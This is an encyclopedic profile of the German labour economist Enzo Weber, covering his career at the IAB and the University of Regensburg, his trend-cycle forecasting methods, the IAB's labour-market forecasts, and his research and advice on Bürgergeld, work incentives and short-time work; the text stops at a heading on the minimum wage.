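# Enzo Weber, labour economist: career, research, policy advice and views on AI and jobs

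## Who is Enzo Weber, and how did he come to hold two posts?

Enzo Weber is a German macroeconomist who studies and forecasts the labour market. He heads the research department "Forecasts and Macroeconomic Analyses" at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg, the research arm of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. He also holds a chair in empirical economics at the University of Regensburg. He took up both posts in spring 2011, when he was about 30.

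Much of Weber's news coverage comes from his comments on the Labour Market Barometer, the IAB's early indicator for the next three months. The IAB compiles it from the Federal Employment Agency's monthly survey of all its local offices. The scale runs from 90 (very bad) to 110 (very good), and each press release includes a comment from Weber. On 25 November 2026 the IAB (2026) reported a fall of 0.4 points to 99.7, just under the neutral mark of 100. Weber commented that the labour market was not yet out of trouble, because the crisis in industry and an ageing population outweighed the brighter signs in the economy. The release went out at 9.30 am, and by 12.19 pm the portal news.de had the same remark in a story drawn from news agency copy, Knauth's *Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). Between barometer releases, Weber also writes a monthly assessment of the economy, usually with his IAB colleagues Hermann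 Gartner or Anja Bauer.

Media Tenor's *Fuest vor Felbermayr und Feld* (2021) gives a rough measure of Weber's media prominence. It ranks the economists whom 28 leading German media quoted most, based on coverage read by the Zurich firm's coders rather than counted by software. Weber came eighth in the year to June 2020 and thirteenth the year after. The top four economists on the earlier list all ran whole research institutes, whereas Weber ran one department. Both years overlap with the pandemic, when journalists wanted economists' views more than usual, so the ranks are a poor guide to 2026.

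### From Berlin to Regensburg

Weber comes from Berlin and studied economics there, at the Freie Universität, from 2001 to 2005. He worked at the university's Institute of Statistics and Econometrics and took his doctorate in 2007. He also taught at the institute, according to *Professor Enzo Weber*, a page by the consultancy Berlin Economics. The University of Regensburg's English-language staff page gives his job at the Freie Universität as "assistant professor", while the IAB's English-language profile gives it as "research assistant". "Research assistant" is the better translation. The fullest dated account of his early career, Andrea Kargus's 2011 portrait in the IAB's magazine, IAB-Forum, uses the German word *Mitarbeiter*, the ordinary title for someone who works at a university institute while writing a doctorate.

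Weber's dissertation, *Convergence, Business Cycles, Economic Growth and Financial Markets in Asia Pacific*, does not deal with German jobs. The Freie Universität accepted it on 25 May 2007, with Jürgen Wolters and Peter Kuhbier as referees. It is freely available in the university's repository, where the entry for Weber (2007) lists three essays. No publisher seems to have issued it, since the IAB library's record gives only Berlin, the year and a length of 107 pages.

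In the first essay, Weber tested whether the economies of the region move together in the long run and in the short run. The output of two countries can drift upward for decades with no fixed level to return to, while some combination of the two series, such as $y_t - \beta x_t$, keeps returning to a stable value. Econometricians call such series cointegrated and read this as a sign of a long-run tie. In the short run, countries can share booms and slumps. Weber found broad evidence of long-run ties but only partial evidence of common cycles. He also found that several countries led the others.

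The second essay is about exports and investment as sources of growth. Here he used error correction models, in which the change in a series depends partly on how far it strayed from its long-run relation in the period before. With two series, the core of such a model is

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha\,(y_{t-1} - \beta x_{t-1}) + \dots + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly the gap closes, the dots stand for recent changes in both series, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the surprise in period $t$. The estimates confirmed that exports and investment were crucial to Asian growth. Weber then compared the surprises across countries to see how closely the region hung together.

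The third essay covers currencies, money markets and share prices from 1999 to 2006. These markets react to one another simultaneously, so a plain correlation cannot separate cause from effect. Weber used a model that lets the size of the fluctuations change over time (a multivariate EGARCH model) to estimate the immediate effect of each market on the others. He mostly moved away from Asia in his later work, but he continued to separate lasting movements from passing ones and went on to apply this approach to unemployment.

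One of the essays had already appeared as Weber (2006), *Macroeconomic integration in Asia Pacific*, a discussion paper of the Collaborative Research Centre on "Economic Risk" at Berlin's Humboldt University. Weber was a member of the centre. He was also a visiting researcher at the Japan Center for Economic Research in Tokyo and a postdoc at the University of Mannheim, but his published profiles give no dates for either stay. In 2009 the University of Regensburg made him a junior professor of economics, a fixed-term post that German universities use as a route to a full chair. He also served for a time as a research professor in the IAB's leadership. He had therefore already worked for both institutions when they gave him permanent roles in the spring of 2011.

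### What the IAB is, and what his department does

The IAB was founded in 1967 because of worries about technology. According to its annual report for 2007, experts in the 1960s feared that automating production would destroy a great many jobs, or at least disrupt working lives in ways nobody had seen before. The heads of the Federal Employment Service, the agency's predecessor, began to sketch a research programme around the new year of 1965. A working group on structural change in the economy then proposed tasks for the institute.

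For decades the institute was a department of the service's head office. According to the IAB's description of itself, it has been a "special office" of the Federal Employment Agency since 2004, and a job notice from the IAB (2025) still uses that term. So the institute is no longer in the head office but is still part of the agency.

Weber often comments on programmes run by his institute's parent body, so the institute's independence matters when reading his public statements. The main safeguard is that its mandate is set by statute. According to an older review by the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science policy, one book of the Social Code requires the IAB to research the labour market and occupations, above all the effects of employment programmes and how these differ by region. Another book has added the effects of basic income support since 2003.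 The institute also says that freedom of research and publication lets it give critical advice, and IAB's *Mission Statement* commits it to scientific independence while it receives public money. These are the institute's own statements, and what its researchers publish is a better test. Weber, for example, has written on whether job seekers found work less often after Germany reformed its basic income support and renamed it Bürgergeld in 2023.

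When Weber took over the department, it was called "Forecasts and Structural Analyses" (*Prognosen und Strukturanalysen*). By March 2023, when Keitel (2023) interviewed him about that spring's forecast in *IAB-Prognose 2023*, it had its present name, *Prognosen und gesamtwirtschaftliche Analysen*. Berlin Economics' page still uses the older name. The department's core work has changed less than its name. In 2011 it forecast unemployment and the need for skilled workers over short and long horizons, and tried to separate the effects of the business cycle, demography and structural change. It also ran the IAB Job Vacancy Survey, which has run since 1989 and, according to the IAB's own history, measures how many workers German establishments want and how they recruit them. Weber's current project list still includes short-term forecasting and hiring, along with working hours, the public cost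 of unemployment, the war in Ukraine and artificial intelligence.

He saw specialisation as the department's advantage. He told the magazine in 2011 that Germany had many forecasting institutes, but only the IAB specialised in the labour market.

### Why he wanted both

Weber gave his reasons in the same portrait, headlined "Occupation: interface researcher". He had known that he did not want a purely university career, but not what the other part would be. He said that combining scientific grounding with practical use was a challenge found "on neither of these two sides alone". An adviser has to maintain academic standards and still deliver something people can use, and he saw the job as reconciling these demands and the effort they require.

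There was also a research argument. Labour economics had become mainly a study of microdata, or records on individual people and firms. Few people were applying the tools of macroeconometrics, the statistical analysis of whole economies over time, to the labour market. Weber thought the IAB could make a name for itself by combining the two fields. The full title of his chair, "Empirical Economics, especially Macroeconometrics and Labour Market", includes both. An old text from the chair's website, preserved as a sample sentence in the online dictionary PONS, mentions close ties with the IAB.

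German universities and research institutes often fill such double posts through a joint appointment (*gemeinsame Berufung*). They agree on one candidate, then the university makes that person a professor and the institute puts them in charge of a department or the whole institute. The professor usually teaches less than colleagues do, and a contract settles which side pays the salary. The institute gets someone with academic standing and access to doctoral students, and the university gets a researcher with data and staff it could not afford by itself. Weber's appointment appears to fit this pattern, since he received the chair and the department together. Joachim Möller, the IAB's director at the time, was also a Regensburg professor. Neither employer's profile of Weber covers the terms of his appointment or how he divides his week between the two cities, which are about 100 kilometres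 apart.

RePEc, a database of economics papers, lists four affiliations for Weber, each weighted at 25 per cent: the IAB, the Regensburg economics faculty, an institute within that faculty, and the Leibniz Institute for East and Southeast European Studies, also in Regensburg. RePEc uses these weights to rank institutions, so they do not show how he divides his working time.

Weber has a looser connection to the last of the four, the Leibniz institute. In 2011 he was a research fellow of the Regensburg institute for East European studies, which has since become part of it. In 2022 the Leibniz institute published a working paper by Matthias Neuenkirch, Maria Repko and Weber on how financial markets judged Western support for Ukraine. He is also a research fellow of IZA, for many years a labour economics institute in Bonn with a worldwide network of researchers. The institute is now in liquidation,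 and LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, coordinates the network. IZA's *Enzo Weber* page still lists him as a fellow.

The barometer release of 25 November 2026 names Weber as head of the IAB department, one of his two main posts. The evidence for the other, his university chair, is a little weaker because the university's staff page is undated. But the page lists him as the holder, with a room number and office hours by appointment, and nothing points to a change.

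### What the figures count

Reports on the German labour market use several measures of work that sound alike and can move in opposite directions.

The widest measure is the number of *employed persons*. It counts everyone who does paid work for at least an hour a week: employees, civil servants, the self-employed, relatives who help in a family business, and people whose only job is a minijob, which has a low cap on monthly pay and lower contributions. The number of *jobs subject to social security contributions* is narrower. It covers regular employment that pays into the pension, health and unemployment funds, and excludes civil servants, the self-employed and people with only a minijob. Forecasters watch this figure closely because these jobs fund most of the welfare state.

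In its statistics, the Federal Employment Agency counts people as *unemployed* if they have registered with an employment agency or job centre, work fewer than 15 hours a week or not at all, and are looking for more work and available for it. A registered job seeker with a ten-hour job can therefore be both employed and unemployed. People who want work but have not registered are not counted as unemployed.

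*Labour force potential* adds together the employed, the unemployed and a hidden reserve of people who would work under better conditions, such as those who gave up looking for a job in a slump. Nobody registers as hidden reserve, so the IAB has to estimate it, which makes the total less reliable than a count of insured jobs. Labour force potential sets a rough upper limit on how far employment can grow.

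An IAB forecast for 2025, released through the press service idw, shows that employment measures can move in opposite directions. The forecasters expected the number of employed people to fall but the number of jobs subject to social security contributions to rise. They expected part-time work to account for all of that rise, while full-time jobs, minijobs and self-employment declined. They still expected total hours worked to rise by 0.2 per cent, to 61.47 billion. They forecast that labour force potential would grow by about 50,000 people to 48.71 million, but warned that ageing would increasingly hinder further growth.

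## What does he research, and how does he forecast the labour market?

Weber studied stock markets and interest rates before he turned to the labour market, and he kept publishing on them for years afterwards. His publication list at RePEc includes a 2012 article on Chinese stock markets with Yanqun Zhang, a 2013 article on US interest rates with Jürgen Wolters, who had refereed his dissertation, and a 2015 article on international share prices with Till Strohsal. By then he had also circulated discussion papers on the labour market, one with Sabine Klinger on unemployment and vacancies in 2012 and one with Christian Hutter on forecasting unemployment in 2013. His methods changed much less than his subject. In 2011 he had split US output into a lasting part and a temporary part, and he and Klinger did much the same for the German labour market.

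### Trend and cycle

Suppose unemployment rises by 100,000. If those people will find work again once the economy recovers, the government needs to bridge a slump. If their jobs have gone for good, it needs to think about retraining. Nobody can observe the split directly, so economists estimate it with an unobserved components model, which treats the observed series $y_t$ as the sum of a trend and a cycle:

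$$y_t = \tau_t + c_t$$

In a simple version the trend is a random walk, which stays wherever the last shock left it, while the cycle fades:

$$\tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad c_t = \phi\,c_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose unemployment starts at 2.80 million with the cyclical component at zero, and half of any cyclical movement disappears each quarter ($\phi = 0.5$). If 100,000 more people lose their jobs, unemployment rises to 2.90 million in the first quarter, whether the rise is cyclical or part of the trend. If the whole rise is cyclical, unemployment then falls to 2.85 million, then 2.825 million, and continues back towards 2.80 million. If 40,000 of the rise belongs to the trend, it falls to 2.87 million, then 2.855 million, and eventually settles at 2.84 million.

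Economists can separate trend from cycle only with later figures, and they usually do this with the Kalman filter. The filter forecasts each period from the one before, compares the forecast with the actual figure, and divides the error between trend and cycle according to how much each tends to move.

Weber's versions usually let shocks to the trend and the cycle be correlated. For example, a new technology might immediately raise what an economy can produce, while actual output takes time to catch up, so the trend jumps and the cycle drops. If the shocks can be correlated and the trend is a random walk, the cycle must depend on at least its last two values for the data to determine a unique split between trend and cycle.

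### What fractional trends add

A random walk is a strong assumption, because it means that a shock to the trend neither fades nor grows. Hartl, Tschernig and Weber (2020), in *Fractional trends and cycles in macroeconomic time series*, estimate how long shocks last instead of fixing it beforehand. (Tobias Hartl and Rolf Tschernig were Weber's colleagues at Regensburg.) Apart from a straight line, their trend is a weighted sum of all past shocks,

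$$x_t = \eta_t + w_1\eta_{t-1} + w_2\eta_{t-2} + \dots, \qquad w_j = \frac{j+d-1}{j}\,w_{j-1}, \quad w_0 = 1$$

and a single number $d$, the order of integration, sets the weights:

| Order $d$ | Shock now | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1 (random walk) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

If the order of integration is below 1, shocks fade, though far more slowly than in an ordinary cycle. If it is above 1, they build up and produce a smooth trend that changes direction gradually. A model that assumes a random walk when the true order is above 1 overestimates the size of the trend shocks, so the estimated trend is jagged and the estimated cycle is mostly noise.

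That was a known weakness of these models, and the fractional version largely removes it. The three economists tried it on US GDP, industrial production, private investment and personal consumption. With a random-walk trend, the estimated cycle shot up just before recessions. With a fractional trend, it climbed steadily through upswings, and for industrial production it picked out every officially dated US recession. This result is appealing partly because it looks the way economists think a business cycle should look. The data on $d$ are thin. Hartl and colleagues cite an earlier estimate for US GDP by Müller and Watson with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.44, which comfortably includes the random walk.

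In the companion paper, *Fractional trends in unobserved components models* (2020), Hartl, Tschernig and Weber apply a harder test. They extract one common trend from three measures of US inflation and estimate its order at 0.476. At that order, about 14 per cent of a shock remains after twelve periods, whereas all of it would remain in a random walk. When they set the order to 1, which makes the trend a random walk, each estimated shock tended to be followed by one in the opposite direction. The model assumes that shocks are unpredictable, so the random-walk version violates its own assumption here, whatever one thinks a trend should look like.

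The paper also makes the filter faster. In a fractional model every past shock matters, so the list the filter has to carry grows with each observation. Hartl and colleagues shorten the list and correct for the error this causes. The results stay the same, and in their application the filter ran about 150 times faster. Both papers contribute methods, but they use US data and neither examines employment, so their value for forecasting German jobs is still mostly potential.

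### Germany's job boom and the break with GDP

RePEc collects citations mechanically and warns that it has analysed only a minority of works, so its data is better for seeing who uses Weber's research than for choosing his main labour papers. The Kiel Institute for the World Economy, which publishes competing forecasts, cited papers by Weber and his co-authors on labour supply and working hours in its 2023 reports, and his study of the Bürgergeld reform in 2024. Going by journal and subject, four articles stand out, and all concern the same puzzle.

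Employment in Germany began a long rise in the mid-2000s, after the Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, though the timing alone does not show that the reforms caused it. They reorganised job placement, loosened the rules on agency work and minijobs, and merged two benefits for people without work into one that was less generous for many of the long-term unemployed.

Klinger and Weber's *Decomposing Beveridge Curve Dynamics by Correlated Unobserved Components* (2016), in the Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics, examines the puzzle using the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment. A boom moves the economy along the curve, with more vacancies and fewer people out of work. If employers and job seekers find each other more easily, the whole curve shifts inward. Klinger and Weber applied the trend-cycle split to German data to separate lasting shifts from cyclical ones,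 and found a lasting improvement in matching after the reforms.

Britta Gehrke and Weber then used data for Germany and Spain to examine whether the effects of reforms differ between recessions and expansions. *Identifying asymmetric effects of labor market reforms* (2018), published in the European Economic Review, found that reforms introduced in a recession had much weaker benefits in the short run. This is a problem because politicians tend to find the will for such reforms when the economy is doing badly, as Germany's was.

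The broadest of the four is *Which factors were behind Germany's labour market upswing?* (2022), by Hutter, Francesco Carbonero, Klinger, Carsten Trenkler and Weber, again in the Oxford Bulletin. The team estimated many possible causes together in one model of German data. According to the summary in the IAB's March forecast (IAB 2026), three things mattered besides the business cycle: a growing supply of workers, better matching, and firms' greater willingness to create jobs. One would expect better matching if the reform of job placement worked. But a growing labour supply has other sources too, including immigration, and a model of the whole economy cannot separate the effect of one law from everything else that changed in those years. The finding therefore supports the view that the Hartz reforms helped, but not that they caused the whole boom.

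The fourth article deals with a stranger development, that jobs kept growing when output did not. In *GDP-employment decoupling in Germany* (2020), in Structural Change and Economic Dynamics, Klinger and Weber let the link between the two vary over time. In simplified form,

$$\Delta e_t = a_t + b_t\,\Delta y_t$$

where $\Delta e_t$ is employment growth, $\Delta y_t$ is GDP growth, $b_t$ is the current strength of the link and $a_t$ is job growth that owes nothing to current output. They found that the link had weakened and that $a_t$ had become large. Since the financial crisis of 2009, employment has withstood downturns much better than before.

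Later figures fit this pattern. GDP shrank by 0.9 per cent in 2023 and 0.5 per cent in 2024, yet the number of employed persons rose by 306,000 and then by 52,000, according to the IAB's March 2026 figures. The forecasters attribute this to firms that struggle to find workers and so keep the ones they have through a slump. They add that firms are less likely to do this when they doubt their own future, as many German manufacturers now do. If $b_t$ is small, a recovery in GDP also brings few new jobs, as has happened in 2026.

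### How the Barometer works

The IAB uses its Barometer, which it began in November 2008, to forecast the labour market over the next three months. The Barometer is the simple average of two components based on the local agencies' answers, one predicting seasonally adjusted unemployment and the other predicting employment. In November 2026 the IAB put the unemployment component at 100.0 and the employment component at 99.4, giving a Barometer of 99.7.

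A value of 100 means that the agencies expect no change. It doesn't measure the level of unemployment, so the Barometer can stand at 100 with three million people out of work. A higher score is better on both components, so a rise in the unemployment component points to falling unemployment. Seasonal adjustment matters because unemployment varies with the time of year. The IAB updates its adjustment procedure with new data, so past values of the Barometer can change. In some winters Weber and Doris Söhnlein have also published separate estimates of how the weather affects unemployment, according to his IAB profile.

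A single month's reading can mislead. In October the IAB (2026) reported that the employment component had risen by 0.6 points to 100.1, its largest gain since the recovery from the pandemic, and that the headline figure had passed 100 for the first time since the start of the year. A month later the component fell by 0.7 points, which more than erased the gain. The ifo Institut's *Unternehmen planen mit weniger Personal (November 2026)* (2026) reported that the institute's employment barometer, based on a survey of firms, also fell, from 95.5 points in October to 94.7, its first fall after three increases. Local agencies and employers see different sides of the market, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either number alone. Both indicate a labour market that is flat or slightly shrinking.

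### The September 2026 forecast

For longer horizons, Weber's department publishes a full forecast, usually in March and September. Hermann Gartner, Timon Hellwagner, Markus Hummel, Hutter, Benjamin Lochner, Susanne Wanger, Weber and Gerd Zika wrote the latest one, which the IAB (2026) published on 24 September. They expect GDP to grow by 1.2 per cent in 2026, but they also expect unemployment to rise by 50,000, the number of employed persons to fall by 210,000 and labour force potential to fall by 70,000.

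GDP and employment are the easier pair to reconcile. The team expects total hours worked to rise by 0.2 per cent, so output per hour must grow by about 1 per cent for GDP to grow by 1.2 per cent. A loss of 210,000 workers is just under 0.5 per cent of the 46 million employed, so the average worker must work roughly 0.7 per cent more hours for the total to rise. Part of this increase comes from 2026 having more working days than 2025, which by itself adds a quarter of a percentage point to GDP.

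The growth also comes from exports and government spending, which create few jobs. Chemical exporters have gained from a drop in EU imports from the Gulf states and China. Even so, the IAB (2026) expects industry excluding construction to lose 160,000 jobs over the year. It expects public services, education and health to gain 170,000, mainly because of childcare and an ageing population. Jobs subject to social security contributions are expected to fall by 70,000 to 34.89 million, entirely because of a decline in full-time work. The other 140,000 of the fall in employment is outside these jobs, as self-employment and minijobs both shrink.

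Unemployment and labour force potential take more care. In the IAB's accounts,

$$\text{potential} = \text{employed} + \text{unemployed (ILO)} + \text{hidden reserve}$$

The International Labour Organization (ILO) defines unemployment much more strictly than the German register does, leaving out anyone who does even an hour of paid work a week. The March forecast put potential in 2025 at 48.658 million, employment at 45.982 million and the hidden reserve at 1.024 million. That leaves 1.652 million unemployed by the ILO definition, compared with 2.948 million on the register.

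Potential falls by 70,000 and employment by 210,000, so unemployment and the hidden reserve must together grow by 140,000. If ILO unemployment rises by the same 50,000 as registered unemployment, the hidden reserve grows by 90,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the two measures of unemployment can move in different directions. In 2023, registered unemployment rose by 191,000, while the ILO figure implied by the same table fell slightly.

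A rule change makes the comparison even harder in 2026. Germany now expects more parents on benefits to be available for work, so the agency counts them as unemployed. Some of the 50,000 therefore did not lose a job. In 2025, the hidden reserve included 599,000 people in labour market programmes such as training.

The team stresses demography, and ageing and low net immigration are indeed reducing the number of available workers. The forecasters call this the first such decline, although their own March table shows that potential also fell by 60,000 in the pandemic year 2020. By simple accounting, however, the smaller workforce explains only a third of the 2026 job loss. If a shortage of people were the main problem, unemployment should be falling. Most of the loss seems to come from weak demand for labour, above all in industry, and from workers whose skills do not match the vacancies. The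 smaller workforce plays a larger part in the team's forecast for 2027, in which employment and potential each fall by 140,000 and unemployment rises by only 20,000.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

The forecast for 2025 was very close, but the IAB (2025) published it in September of that year, when most of the year was over and an annual average is hard to get badly wrong. The team expected 159,000 more unemployed, and the increase was 161,000. It expected 5,000 more employed persons, and there were 5,000 fewer. GDP grew by 0.2 per cent, as forecast. Repeating the changes of 2024 would have missed by 17,000 on unemployment and by 57,000 on employment, so the team did better than that simple method. It was a little too optimistic on two other measures. It expected total hours worked to stay the same, but they fell by 0.2 per cent. It also expected 42,000 more jobs subject to social security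 contributions, but the increase was 28,000.

The September 2025 forecast also covered 2026, which was a much harder job. The same eight economists have revised those numbers twice:

| Forecast for 2026 | September 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.1% | +0.8% | +1.2% |
| Employed persons | −18,000 | −93,000 | −210,000 |
| Jobs subject to social security contributions | +43,000 | −32,000 | −70,000 |
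| Registered unemployed | −3,000 | +38,000 | +50,000 |
| Labour force potential | −35,000 | −41,000 | −70,000 |

The first GDP forecast was almost identical to the latest one, partly by luck. The war in Iran, which the team could not have foreseen in September 2025, took 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points off growth in the March forecast, but stronger exports have since made up for it. The team was far too optimistic about what this growth would do for jobs. Measured against the latest figures, a forecast of no change in employment or unemployment would have been about as accurate, slightly worse on employment and slightly better on unemployment.

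Most of the IAB's forecast errors fall within its published margins. The IAB sets its intervals so that two out of three outcomes should land inside them. For employment in 2026, the September 2025 interval was plus or minus 220,000, which includes a fall of 210,000. The March interval was plus or minus 100,000, and the latest figure lies just outside it. Since a third of outcomes should fall outside the intervals, one miss of that size is not a cause for concern.

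These comparisons use the newest forecast in place of the outcome because the year is not over. Registered unemployment already supports its unemployment figure. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026), the Federal Employment Agency's monthly release, reports 2.936 million unemployed in November, 51,000 more than a year earlier. The forecast rise of 50,000 is close to this, though not strictly comparable because it refers to the average for the whole year. The employment forecast can't be checked until the annual figures are available.

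## Whom does he advise, and what does he argue for in public?

Weber gives much of his policy advice in papers with many authors, submitted by the IAB. His IAB profile mentions governments, parliaments, parties and associations in Germany and abroad without naming any, but the publication list below it includes statements for the German Council of Economic Experts, the official panel that reports each year on the German economy. Weber is not a member of the Council, but he co-wrote two IAB statements for each of its hearings on 13 October 2023 and 17 October 2024. One of the 2023 statements, with Timon Hellwagner, Benjamin Lochner and Susanne Wanger, covered population projections and the hours people want to work. The other, by 17 authors, assessed the labour market in general. The 2024 statements covered the state of the labour market (nine authors) and structural change (18 authors).

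His contribution to the Bundestag hearing of 4 November 2024 was also in writing. The labour committee was considering a government bill to modernise unemployment insurance. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2024) names nine organisations and three individual experts, including the Federal Employment Agency but neither the IAB nor Weber. The IAB sent a statement, *SGB-III-Modernisierungsgesetz* (Anger, Berger and colleagues, 2024), which the committee filed as unsolicited. Weber was one of the statement's 32 authors.

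These are occasional contributions. Besides his two main posts, he also has formal roles, including membership of IAB working groups on the minimum wage and on the digital and ecological transformation. He became a consultant and research affiliate at Berlin Economics in 2008, three years before he took up either main post. The firm mainly advises governments and central banks in eastern Europe. According to IAB-Forum, his subjects in 2011 included exchange rates and inflation. The firm's page about him is undated, so it is weak evidence that he still works there.

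### What Bürgergeld did to job findings

The Bürgergeld reform of 2023 relaxed the rules for job seekers. As Anger and colleagues explain, a breach of duty had previously cost a recipient 30 per cent of the standard benefit for three months. Under the original Bürgergeld rules, a first breach cost 10 per cent for one month, a second 20 per cent for two months, and any further breach 30 per cent for three months. Germany had already suspended most sanctions in the second half of 2022.

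*The Dovish Turnaround* (Weber, 2024) uses large administrative datasets and a control group to estimate how much each change reduced moves from unemployment into work. In *Bürgergeld* (Weber, 2025), his slides for a talk in September 2025, he plots the job entry rate of people on basic income support beside that of people on unemployment insurance, who come under a different law. A general slump should lower both rates. If the rate for people on basic income support falls more, the new rules may explain the difference.

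The moratorium on sanctions reduced job findings by 4 per cent, and the Bürgergeld reform reduced them by almost 6 per cent in its first year. These are relative changes. If 25 out of 1,000 unemployed recipients would otherwise have found work in a given month, a 6 per cent reduction means 23 or 24 do. Weber also found that other factors reduced job findings more than the reform did.

The estimate for the moratorium is less stable than the one for the reform. IAB's *The dovish turnaround* (2024), the announcement of a January 2024 seminar, put the effect of the moratorium at more than 7 per cent and that of the reform at more than 6 per cent, about half of what the reforms of the 2000s had gained. By the discussion paper, the estimate for the moratorium had fallen by almost half, while the one for the reform had hardly changed. The Journal of Policy Analysis and Management published the study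 in October 2024.

The reform's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2022 and 2023. Weber lists the moratorium, the arrival of Ukrainian refugees, a higher minimum wage and the downturn as overlapping influences. The refugees especially complicate the comparison because they entered basic income support, not unemployment insurance. If the two groups were simply compared, the time newcomers need to learn German and find a job would look like an effect of the reform. The downturn may also have hurt the long-term unemployed more than people who had just lost a job. The study covers only the short run, so it can't show whether people who searched for longer found better jobs.

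The employer-funded German Economic Institute in Cologne cited the study when it welcomed tougher sanctions (IW, 2025). Weber is more cautious about sanctions. At the September 2025 event, according to Forum New Economy's *New Economy Short Cut² ReLive* (2025), he called weak demand for labour the main problem and argued that sanctions push people into jobs that are often badly paid and short-lived. He wants clear obligations without excessive pressure, more support from caseworkers and more training. His word "turnaround" is also open to dispute. Gellermann, Ramos Lobato and Penz (2025), two IAB researchers and a labour ministry official, argue that Bürgergeld was not a radical change of course.

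### A temporary incentive to take a job

In an IAB-Forum article of 26 June 2024, Weber proposed an *Anschubhilfe*, a start-up incentive for Bürgergeld recipients who take a job. Recipients keep the first €100 they earn and up to 30 per cent of anything above that, and the state deducts the remainder from their benefit. The *Anschubhilfe* would reduce the share deducted for a limited time after someone starts work. To use illustrative rates, if the state deducts 80 per cent, €500 more in pay raises a person's income by only €100. If it deducts 40 per cent, the gain is €300.

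If the state let everyone keep more of their benefit permanently, more people would qualify for it, and some who earn slightly too much would cut their hours to get it. Anger and colleagues expect second earners in couples especially to cut their hours. They also warn that a broad subsidy for low pay would push wages down as far as the minimum wage allows. A temporary incentive for new jobs avoids most of these problems, although it still pays some people who would have taken a job anyway.

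The government instead chose a single payment of €1,000. To receive it, a long-term unemployed person would have had to work for a year, the last six months without Bürgergeld. Robert Habeck, then economy minister, defended the plan as an idea from labour research, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Habeck justifies the 1,000 euro incentive*. Andrea Nahles, who heads the Federal Employment Agency, told WirtschaftsWoche in an interview that her staff did not need it, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Andrea Nahles expresses her disapproval towards the proposed €1,000 incentive*. The economists Philip Jung and Moritz Kuhn expected moderate effects, according to TU Dortmund's *Commentary in the FAZ on the planned bonus for the long-term unemployed* (2024).

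In its statement, the IAB criticised the details of the bonus. It argued that people who care mostly about the present would not respond much to money that arrives after more than a year. Someone who has been unemployed for eleven months might wait another month to qualify. Job centres would have to process applications from people who were no longer their clients. The household's other income would also affect how much a person had to earn to leave Bürgergeld, so some would get the bonus for a tiny rise in pay while others had no chance of getting it.

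Still, the bonus would have paid for itself if it had put only about 2,400 more people in work for a year. About 69,000 long-term unemployed people left unemployment for a job in 2022 and had regular work both six and twelve months later. Anger and colleagues subtract roughly 10,000 who had gaps in between, which leaves 59,000 people and a cost of at most €59 million. An unemployed person on basic income support cost public budgets over €25,000 that year, according to an estimate Weber helped produce.

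The statement concluded that the bonus would help only a small group and create a lot of paperwork. It recommended instead either lower withdrawal rates, which could be more generous for a time, or expanding the existing *Einstiegsgeld*, a discretionary payment to people who start work. The first option is close to Weber's proposal, but Weber co-wrote the statement, so it is not an outside endorsement. It also recommended testing such incentives in field experiments, which would give better evidence than any of the arguments so far. The governing coalition broke apart two days after the hearing, and the bonus did not become law.

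### What later reform did

The next government planned tougher sanctions in basic income support. On 17 December 2025 the cabinet adopted a bill to replace Bürgergeld with a new *Grundsicherung*, according to an editors' note in Ortmann (2025), in *Bürgergeld und soziale Ungleichheit*. Under the draft that the IW examined, a breach of duty would again reduce the standard benefit by 30 per cent for three months. Anyone who refused a job could lose the whole standard benefit for one month, or for two if the offer remained open.

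Weber's estimate of a 6 per cent fall in job findings is not a reliable guide to how much the new rules will raise them, because Bürgergeld changed more than sanctions and employers now have fewer vacancies to fill. In its comments on the draft, the IAB (2026) noted that the official evaluation of Bürgergeld was still unfinished and declined to assess measures on which it had no findings.

Weber is closer to the government on the structure of benefits. Low earners may deal with Bürgergeld, housing benefit and a child supplement, each with its own rules on earnings. Bruckmeier and Weber (2025) argue for combining benefits. If that is impossible, they would at least align the earnings rules and let the authorities exchange data. The government's welfare commission has also proposed merging the three benefits. Gottschalk and Schuster-Johnson (2026) estimate that the merger, together with new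 earnings rules, could free up €4 billion to €5 billion for public budgets.

Forum New Economy also reports Weber's view that better incentives, such as letting people keep a consistent 30 per cent of their earnings, could bring hundreds of thousands into work. That is a much bolder claim than anything in the IAB's statement on the bonus. Weber himself describes vacancies as scarce, so it is hard to see how so many people would find jobs.

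### Short-time work plus retraining

Under short-time work, firms cut hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. This works well in a temporary slump, because the firm keeps experienced staff it will need when orders return. But if the work never comes back, the state is paying people to wait for it, and other employers cannot hire them.

Weber wants to combine the scheme with retraining. He argued for this in a March 2025 commentary in the journal Wirtschaftsdienst, *Beschäftigungssicherung: Kurzarbeit plus Qualifizierung* ("Safeguarding employment: short-time work plus training"). A guest article in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung on 8 April 2024 had called for a policy on industrial change instead of a wave of layoffs. The idea fits his research on trends and cycles, because a policy that keeps people employed and prepares them for other work is useful whether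 a slump passes or lasts.

Good evidence supports the first half of the argument, that unemployment is worth preventing. Anger and colleagues cite Klinger and Weber's 2016 study of German unemployment for the finding that it tends to become entrenched, with people finding it harder to return to work the longer they are out of it. The IAB forecast of September 2026 describes much the same problem. Long-term unemployment is more than 300,000 above its pre-pandemic level, and the unemployed match the skill levels of vacancies less well than they did then. Few workers are losing their jobs by the standards of the 2010s, but those who do now find it much harder to get another.

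It is less clear whether training during short-time work helps enough to justify its cost. Firms have good reason to teach skills they can use themselves, but a worker whose factory is closing needs skills that another employer will pay for. Subsidies may also make workers slower to leave declining firms. Weber says that training for the unemployed works but that Germany has not expanded it, and he wants more training to take place alongside a job. Results for the unemployed do not necessarily apply to people who still have an employer, so this proposal has weaker support than his estimates on Bürgergeld.

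### The minimum wage

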